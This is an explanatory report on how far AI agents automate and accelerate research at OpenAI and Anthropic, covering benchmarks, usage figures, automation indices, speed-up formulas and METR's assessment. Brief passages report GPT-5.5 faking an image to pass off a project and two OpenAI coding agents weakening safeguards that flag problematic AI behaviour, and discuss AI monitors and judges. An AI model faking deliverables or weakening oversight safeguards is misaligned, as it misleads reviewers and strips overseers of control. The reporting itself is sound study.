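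Agents also do fairly well on professional tasks with checkable results. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best pass rate, 45.9%, on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 such tasks from 55 sub-industries. That pass rate is almost three times the record on the Remote Labor Index, but checkability can't account for the whole difference, because the tasks are different and Gemini 4 Carbon is newer than Fable 5.

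Even in mathematics, researchers want more than correct proofs. They also want understanding, which proof checkers can't measure. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

### Reliability and judgement

Where no software checks the answer, occasional mistakes matter more. *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, measures such mistakes with 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the question, these five averaged 86%.

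Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide how badly it can fail. Small error rates also compound over a long job. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would complete 50 steps without a mistake only 22% of the time (0.97^50). Agents can do better if they notice and correct their errors.

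Judgement is harder to test, because experts often disagree about the right answer. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and an estimated 77% for people.

In November, Sarah Wang reran the test on three newer models and published the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*. The other two models scored close to chance. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed could easily score between 40% and 60%, so none of these results is clear evidence of skill. But the test is large enough to show that the best model falls well short of 77%.

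Nobody yet knows which proposals would have led to useful discoveries, so a model could disagree with the experts and still have good taste. Even so, AI's rapid progress in mathematics has not measurably improved its performance on this test.

### Does skill on checkable tasks carry over?

Those who expect it to carry over can point to the Remote Labor Index, where human reviewers judge the work and scores have risen quickly. Models have also improved in ways that tests of correctness don't reward. In the SWE-bench study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality. Developers can also make some kinds of judgement checkable, as FrontierCode does by breaking a maintainer's standards into criteria. Criteria like these can also help train models, in addition to scoring them.

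Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, by contrast, argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. The gap could persist partly because grading criteria and AI judges are imperfect substitutes for an expert, and a model trained to satisfy them may learn to produce work that only looks good.

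The Center for AI Safety found signs of this problem when it built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index. The judge matched human reviewers on older models, but it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human reviewers accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was supposed to come from its 3D model. To catch this, a judge has to open and inspect the 3D file, which current models don't do reliably. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it might be useful for training if people regularly checked its decisions.

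The evidence so far suggests that AI progress partly carries over to real work. AI is getting better at producing finished work that experts accept, including work that software can't check, but it still fails on most of the freelance projects tested. There is much less evidence that it is getting better at deciding which work is worth doing. It can take months or years to learn whether a research direction was worthwhile, whereas a proof checker can score an attempt almost immediately.

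## How much of the labs' own research AI now does

AI research combines work that software can check with work that depends on judgement. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on how much of this work their agents do. The companies collected nearly all these figures themselves and often used their own models to judge the results.

### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The company counts every eight hours of its agents' combined running time as one agent-workday. Before June, the agents' total running time was lower than total human working time.

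This figure measures running time and is a poor measure of output. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates that 3.1 agent-workdays means 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day, spread across agents that often run at the same time. The figure includes subagents, which are agents that other agents start. If three agents spend eight hours each pursuing the same mistake, they add three workdays to the total without advancing the research. But an agent that works well can do far more in eight hours than a person would.

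OpenAI published a second report in November. The October figures below come from accounts of it in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

| OpenAI's measure | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per researcher per workday | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 |
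| Median researcher's daily use of agents | Over $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 |
| 90th-percentile researcher's daily use | Over $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 |
| Unaided success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Unaided success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% |

The dollar figures value the agents' work at the list prices that outside customers pay, so they aren't OpenAI's own costs. At $2,400 a day, a researcher who worked 250 days a year would use $600,000 worth. The median rose by 62% between September and October. OpenAI attributes the increase partly to researchers switching to more expensive models and to changes in how the agents behave, so the agents' useful work probably grew more slowly than the dollar figures.

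Heavy users account for a large part of the total. The researcher at the 90th percentile uses almost ten times as much as the median one. But agents are also widely used. At the busiest point of a typical day, over two thirds of researchers had four or more agents working at once, according to The Rundown AI. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

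Use of AI agents at OpenAI has grown faster in research than elsewhere in the company. OpenAI measured how much text and code its agents produced for each active user. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median rose 56-fold in research, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department.

### What OpenAI's agents do

OpenAI sorted its agents' work using a scheme from Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases:

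- deciding what to work on and where to put resources
- designing research ideas and engineering specifications
- building code and datasets
- running training, tests and hardware
- analysing experiments and models
- communicating findings and decisions

In January, agents mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. OpenAI found that every category had grown by August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a tiny share of the total.

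That share is a poor measure of who makes the decisions, because the company counted tokens. A decision to abandon a project can take one sentence, while a program takes thousands of lines. Planning would therefore account for few of the tokens even if agents did a lot of it. But other evidence, including interviews with the researchers, suggests that people still make most of the important choices.

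Technical support provides the clearest sign that agents have replaced some human work. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. This evidence comes from researchers increasingly choosing to ask an agent rather than a colleague, and it doesn't depend on an AI judge or on anyone's estimate of time saved.

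OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Agents probably contributed, but OpenAI's computing power also grew a great deal over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI's success rates come from an AI classifier that examines researchers' sessions with coding agents and judges whether the agent completed the task. The company groups the tasks by how long they would probably take a person. In its September analysis, it left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. This probably favours work with a clear result, such as fixing a bug.

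Between March and October, unaided success doubled on tasks of two to four hours and nearly tripled on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison. It warned that researchers may have changed what they gave agents, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

Agents' success depends heavily on the kind of task. Between 1 August and 18 October, they succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and sends its answers to users. Monitoring may be easier because the agent has a narrow goal and can look for known warning signs, whereas serving code has to be fast and work correctly with a large existing system.

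With a difference that large, a change in the mix of tasks can look like progress. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work, the overall success rate would be about 36% when monitoring made up a fifth of the tasks and about 47% when it made up two fifths, even if the agents had not improved at either kind. Researchers who come to trust their agents may also give them harder problems, which lowers the success rate and hides an improvement.

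The unaided rates also leave out many tasks that agents finished with some help. In OpenAI's September analysis, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An agent that needs one correction during a day's work can still save a researcher most of the day, but it could not replace the researcher, because somebody has to notice that the correction is needed.

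These rates look low beside METR's benchmark, on which GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. OpenAI's agents succeed unaided a little less than half the time on three-hour tasks, which are about one-thirteenth as long. METR times people who are new to the code and therefore slower than its maintainers. If OpenAI's time estimates assume a researcher who knows the company's systems well, that may explain part of the gap. Researchers' requests are probably also less precise than benchmark instructions.

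### Code at Anthropic

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. In its August risk report, Anthropic called Claude's share a "large majority", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The rate had been flat for the company's first four years. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code, not just suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality.

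It is unclear from the two figures how much code people still write by hand. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of the code and output per engineer was eight times its 2024 level, the other 20% would be 1.6 times an engineer's entire 2024 output. Engineers probably don't type 60% more than they used to. But not all of the remainder is handwritten, and if Claude's true share were 90%, the remainder would be only 0.8 times the 2024 output. One employee reported not having written any code for about five months.

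Some of the new code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes had some value, but four years is a misleading measure of the time saved, because Anthropic would probably never have assigned anyone to the job.

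Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code was worse than their human colleagues' in late 2025 and is now about as good, though not all agree. Claude also reviews every proposed code change before engineers can merge it. In a test on past changes, Anthropic found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website.

Anthropic also rates whole sessions with its coding agent. On the most open-ended problems, Claude succeeded without needing corrections in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. One session followed a routine upgrade that had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the cause. The work took about two hours and would normally have taken two to three days.

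Anthropic's 76% can't be compared with OpenAI's 46% because Anthropic groups sessions by how open-ended the problem is, while OpenAI groups tasks by how long they would take a person. Anthropic's figure also relies on a Claude model's judgment of the sessions, and it can shift from month to month as the workload changes.

The share of code written by AI is also hard to compare between companies. In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. At the time, Claude's share at Anthropic was in the low single digits. Google is unlikely to have been that far ahead, so the two companies were probably counting different things.

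### Anthropic's automation index

Code is only part of AI research, so Anthropic built an index meant to cover all of it. It introduced the index in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, AL0 to AL5, which resembles the scale for self-driving cars. At AL0, AI plays no part in a task. From AL1 to AL3, it moves from assisting people to collaborating with them. At AL4, AI leads, doing most of the task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. At AL5, it works entirely on its own.

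*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes how Anthropic produced the ratings. The company sampled its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and listed about 15,000 tasks in model research and development. It grouped these into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how people and AI carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level. The index gives more weight to tasks that take more human working time.

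By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, and none was fully autonomous. In The Rundown AI's example of work that Claude leads, Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

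The jump from less than 1% to 26% may make the change look more abrupt than it was, because a task counts only once it reaches AL4. If Claude already did nearly half of many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all to AL4 within a few months. Most of the remaining work is now one or two levels below AL4, so the share that Claude leads could rise quickly again. Moving from AL4 to full autonomy is different because people would have to stop supervising.

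Claude did most of the rating, so the results may be biased. A model might overrate AI's contribution, or miss a researcher's contribution made in an unrecorded conversation. Choosing a research direction leaves fewer records than writing code, so the sample may also underrepresent the work that AI does worst. A constant bias would distort the 26% figure more than the increase since February.

Another uncertainty is whether the weights reflect the time people spend on tasks now. If they do, a task loses weight as Claude takes it over, and the index would understate automation. Anthropic plans for outside evaluators embedded in the company to monitor measures like this one, and they could check a sample of the ratings by hand.

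### Tests of Claude as a researcher

Anthropic has also tested parts of the research process separately, and it repeats one of these tests whenever it releases a model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It can rewrite and time the code any number of times during the test. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

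The test shows a large improvement at a narrow skill, but it doesn't mean Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast. The company warns that the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have already optimised the code for expensive training runs, so the remaining gains are smaller. For example, AlphaEvolve, an agent Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, made one important piece of the code for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%. That piece must have accounted for only about a twentieth of the total time.

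In another project, Anthropic gave agents an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. Researchers train a strong model on answers from a weak one and measure how much of the strong model's ability survives. They calculate the share of the gap recovered:

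Share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak model's own score, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a score of 70% would recover half the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, while Claude-based agents recovered 97%. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and shared findings with one another. In the example above, the researchers would have scored 64.6% and the agents 79.4%.

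The agents had much more working time, 800 hours between them, or about ten times what two people would work in a 40-hour week. They also used $18,000 of computing power. A company might still prefer the agents, since it can run many at once and each costs about $22 an hour. A more serious limitation is that their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys. Finding something that scores well in a small experiment is weaker evidence of research skill than finding a method that works in practice. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Because the agents had a numerical score to maximise, the project resembled the checkable tasks on which AI already does best.

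A third study came closer to testing research taste. Anthropic examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers and Claude investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It then gave various Claude models only the work up to that point and had them suggest a next step. Another Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done.

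Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had the better suggestion 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview 64%. With only 129 moments, each figure is uncertain by about eight percentage points, so newer models have probably improved, but it is unclear by how much.

Anthropic chose the moments behind the 64% because the researcher had gone wrong, so the figure doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than the company's researchers. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been a strong one, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If those two rates hold generally, Claude would do better than the researcher overall only if the researcher went wrong in more than about two thirds of decisions, which seems unlikely for skilled people.

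Claude could still be useful as a second opinion. But a researcher in the middle of a session doesn't know when Claude's advice would be better than their own judgment, and always following it would replace many good decisions with worse ones.

### What people still do

At both companies, people still decide which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. They also decide whether to train a larger version of a model, pause it or release it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that "humans are still central to AI development". METR's assessment of Anthropic, as summarised by Globaia, found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

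The main reason is that the models' judgement is still weaker. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed for its November report criticised the agents' research choices and complained about "AI slop", meaning plausible work of little value. But in a survey of 101 people, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep access to the agents for three months.

People also supervise the agents because the agents sometimes do things nobody wants. In October, OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI. Anthropic's automatic monitors blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August, or roughly 20,000. According to IT之家, another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 reach a person. AI therefore does most of the reading in supervision too, and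 people see only the cases it ranks as most urgent.

Anthropic found that as Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck. If reviewers can't keep up, the company has to either delay the code, which limits how much it gains from faster coding, or let AI do more of the reviewing, which leaves people with less control over what goes into their systems.

Anthropic argues that weak judgement may not hold AI research back much. Ideas as important as the transformer come years apart. In between, researchers mostly make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at much of that. The argument is persuasive for engineering problems, where failures are easy to see, but less so for choosing among reasonable-looking experiments that each need scarce computing power. Anthropic reports that its employees now produce far more ideas and tools than the company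 can pursue, which makes it more important to choose well among them.

Agents may already be starting to contribute to the important ideas. OpenAI's interviewees credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra. They said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Credit is hard to assign when an idea comes out of a long exchange between a person and an agent, and people still contributed to the insights that Codex helped with. But one of the researchers had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

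## How much faster AI makes AI research

The typical Anthropic engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024. The company's researchers say they produce about four times as much with AI as without it, and METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. All three figures could be right, because they measure different things.

| Quantity | What it compares |
|---|---|
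| Coding speed | How quickly someone can write a given piece of code, with and without AI |
| Output per person | How much work each person finishes, with and without AI |
| Speed of research labour | How many times faster everyone would have to work, without AI, to be as useful as they are with it |
| Progress multiplier | The speed of overall AI progress, divided by the speed it would have had without AI assistance |

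The numbers usually get smaller further down the table because coding is only part of a researcher's job, some of the extra output has little value, and progress depends on computing power as well as labour.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the speed-up in research labour from AI tools as the value of X at which a company would be equally happy keeping the tools or giving them up and having everyone work X times as fast at everything, including meetings. Hiring X times as many people would be worth much less, because a larger staff has to coordinate more and can't run experiments in parallel when each depends on the last.

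The share of work that AI does is also a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. If AI does 90% of the work, people may still spend most of the day explaining tasks and checking results, so research won't necessarily go ten times as fast.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes one unit of time and coding takes up a fraction p of it. If coding becomes s times as fast, it now takes p/s, while everything else still takes 1 − p. Dividing the old time by the new time gives the overall speed-up:

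S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a project that don't get faster limit how much faster the whole can go. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about computers with several processors. If coding takes half of a project's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole project goes 1/(0.5 + 0.0625), or about 1.8, times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would go only twice as fast.

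After the eightfold speed-up, coding takes up only a ninth of the remaining time, so further improvements to coding tools would barely help. OpenAI expects that in its own research, too, the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Modest help with those tasks is therefore valuable. If AI also made the other half of the work 1.5 times as fast, the overall speed-up would rise from 1.8 to 2.5.

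The law assumes that every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. In practice, researchers can change the mix when one kind of work becomes much faster. For example, a researcher can have an agent write eight versions of an idea and test them all, instead of thinking hard about which is most promising.

Economists measure how easily one kind of work can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers divide their time as productively as possible, the speed-up becomes:

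S = (p·s^(σ−1) + 1 − p)^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is 0, no replacement is possible and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches s^p. In the table, coding is again half of the original work.

| σ | Speed-up if coding is 8 times as fast | Speed-up if coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 4 |
| 1 | 2.8 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.5 | No limit |

### Computing power for experiments

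Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If they work ten times as fast with the same number of chips, they have to wait for results or run smaller experiments. Redwood Research describes this with a simple formula:

R = L^0.55 × C^0.45

R is the speed of software research, L is the speed of research labour and C is the computing power available for experiments, all relative to what they would be without AI. Doubling both L and C doubles R. If AI makes labour four times as fast but computing power stays the same, R is only about 2.1.

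Some AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't directly affect. Redwood attributes about a third of progress to them and two thirds to better algorithms, so the progress multiplier, M, is:

M = ⅔R + ⅓

With labour four times as fast, M is about 1.75. Doubling the pace of progress requires labour to be about 5.3 times as fast.

These constants are informed guesses, and the answer depends heavily on them. Redwood also considers exponents for labour as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7 somewhat plausible. To double progress, labour would need to be 3.7 times as fast with an exponent of 0.7 and 21 times as fast with an exponent of 0.3. The formula also leaves out diminishing returns, which make discoveries harder once researchers have found the easy ones.

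### The staff poll

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude minor tasks that were worth doing only because AI made them easy. Anthropic thought the true effect was somewhat smaller but found the overall claim plausible.

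There are good reasons to discount the figure further. In METR's first trial, developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The poll was also about output rather than the speed of research labour. Someone who finishes four times as many analyses may still wait just as long for a training run, or for a colleague to interpret the results.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, citing a survey of how its staff used its models. In a May review, METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In addition, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

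METR accepted that the risk was very low, but largely because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

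Anthropic used the February survey to argue that a danger was remote and the March poll to illustrate how much AI was helping. Such surveys are weak evidence for either conclusion.

### What fourfold output would mean

Anthropic didn't think fourfold output meant a large increase in the pace of progress. In the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model and its risks, the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", which would be about 40-fold.

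Redwood Research is very sceptical of this conversion. It estimates that making labour about five times as fast would be enough to double progress, and it understands that the AI Futures Project's model would require about eight times. In Redwood's formula, Anthropic's figure corresponds to a labour exponent of about 0.25, which would make computing power three times as important as labour. That is just outside the range Redwood considers plausible. But Anthropic may have meant that progress would double when staff *reported* a fortyfold gain. If staff greatly overestimate their gains, the two positions could be compatible.

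Redwood doubted the poll even more than the conversion. Its analyst's best guess, with low confidence, was that AI made Anthropic's research labour about 1.55 times as fast, and research engineering alone about 1.75 times as fast. By Redwood's formula, a 1.55-times speedup in labour makes progress about 1.2 times as fast.

If the analyst had believed that labour was really four times as fast, their median estimate for the arrival of an automated coder would have dropped from four years away to about 1.3 years. Most of the drop would have come from concluding that current models were closer to an automated coder than they seemed, rather than from expecting faster progress.

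### The argument from code

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to estimate how much AI speeds up research labour without relying on self-reported productivity. METR published his note on its website as a personal opinion, with a warning that others at METR disagreed. Kwa starts from Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code per person and assumes that researchers originally spent half their time coding, that AI helps only with coding, and that new code is as useful as old code.

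If σ is 1, the speed-up is the square root of eight, or about 2.8. The result hardly changes for other values of σ. The table shows three cases worked out from Kwa's equations.

| σ | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent coding | Speed-up of research labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

If code is a poor replacement for other work, researchers spend less time writing it, so coding must have become much faster for them to produce eight times as much. That leaves them far more time for everything else. If code is a good replacement, they spend most of the day writing it, and a smaller gain in coding speed explains the same eightfold increase.

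The eightfold increase also conflicts with the strict form of Amdahl's law. If every project needed fixed proportions of coding and other work, and AI sped up only the coding, Anthropic's code output could have at most doubled. Either researchers have changed the mix of their work, AI also speeds up their other work, or much of the new code is less valuable than the old.

AI often uses more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first developer trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by Kwa's central estimate of this ratio, 1.83, leaves a 4.4-fold increase in useful code, which implies labour 2.1 times as fast. Researchers may also ask for code that barely helps their research, or spend more time coding because AI has made it more fun. After considering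 these problems, Kwa's central estimate of the speedup is about 2.5 times.

Nate Rush, a METR researcher whose comment Kwa quotes, thinks the correction should be larger. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the increase in useful code is closer to 2.5-fold. By the same method, labour is then only 1.6 times as fast, almost exactly Redwood's guess. Rush also thinks no single measure can show what is happening this early.

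Kwa's best reply is that code per person at Anthropic kept rising after AI was already writing most of it. It was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. Since the newer models aren't much more verbose, longer code probably explains little of the later rise. This reply doesn't rule out an increase in low-value code, though, because people are likely to request more of it as it becomes easier to produce.

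The disagreement is also smaller when the estimates are converted from the speed of labour to the speed of progress. Under Redwood's formula, labour that is 1.6 times as fast makes progress about 1.2 times as fast, while Kwa's estimate of 2.5 times for labour makes progress 1.4 times as fast.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, says the data covered pretraining and reinforcement learning and included Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

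METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, Chan and Huamani (2026) report for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models for the work.

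METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how it relates to broader abilities.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Globaia reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on this index before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. The new rate is 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

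Other reasonable analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic had published a lower estimate of about 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer, unreleased models.

The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR adds models from other developers. If Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025, some of its apparent acceleration was only catching up, and 1.4 may be the better estimate. But if other companies' earlier models were better tuned to these benchmarks than to real tasks, their old scores were inflated and 1.4 is too low.

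The shape of the increase is also uncertain. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a sudden jump when Mythos arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. This fits the data quite well, whereas a jump alone doesn't, because scores have also risen faster since then. The acceleration looks real, but part of the faster rate METR measured could be a one-off gain. The newest scores are also less reliable because the benchmarks are running out of hard questions.

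### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not a cause. Factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began. This fits Anthropic's automation index, which shows Claude leading less than 1% of the company's research and development as late as February 2026.

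METR's estimate could be too high or too low. Factors other than AI may explain more of the acceleration than METR thinks. If Anthropic's progress was unusually slow before October 2025, a return to normal would also look like acceleration. But AI may also be closer to automating research than METR thinks.

The effect of AI alone is a little smaller than the headline figure. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast. If the effects of the different causes multiply rather than add, the figure is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which the AI Futures Project also derived from METR's results.

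In Redwood's formula, a multiplier of 1.7 to 1.8 requires research labour to be about four times as fast, a level Redwood had called very unlikely in its response to the Mythos Preview poll. Staff could still have been wrong in March if the later models helped much more.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks labour may be about ten times as fast. Cotra works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. Overall progress depends on both training compute and software, so if compute growth hasn't changed, software must be improving more than twice as fast for the overall rate to double. She puts the software speedup at two to three times. She then assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so labour must rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times.

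Diminishing returns raise Cotra's estimate to ten. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra notes that ten is close to the roughly twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff informally report. The agreement is weak support, because people's reports of their own speed are unreliable and she accepts that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

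If labour were only 2.5 times as fast, as Kwa estimated in July, Redwood's formula would give a multiplier of about 1.4, which is also within the range METR considers possible. The assessment therefore doesn't show whether AI makes Anthropic's researchers a few times as fast or ten times as fast.

### Whether Anthropic has reached its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to Cotra, a model family meets the threshold when the company sees or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Anthropic wrote in its securities filing that month that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

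Anthropic sounded more certain in public than in private. In its public risk report in August, it wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

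METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The estimate of the speedup is so uncertain that a rule that depends on whether progress is 1.9 or 2.1 times as fast gives the company a lot of room to decide when the rule applies.

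### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, and METR reports that the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions affected the evidence behind them.

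According to Bot Mutiny, METR said it had seen evidence it could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark trend but can't check the 80% figure.

Publishing the hidden evidence might not settle the matter. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers and Anthropic's remain very uncertain. METR also acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

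Bot Mutiny describes other reasons for caution. Midway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on that question. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also recognises that it could lose access in future if it criticises a company's redactions.

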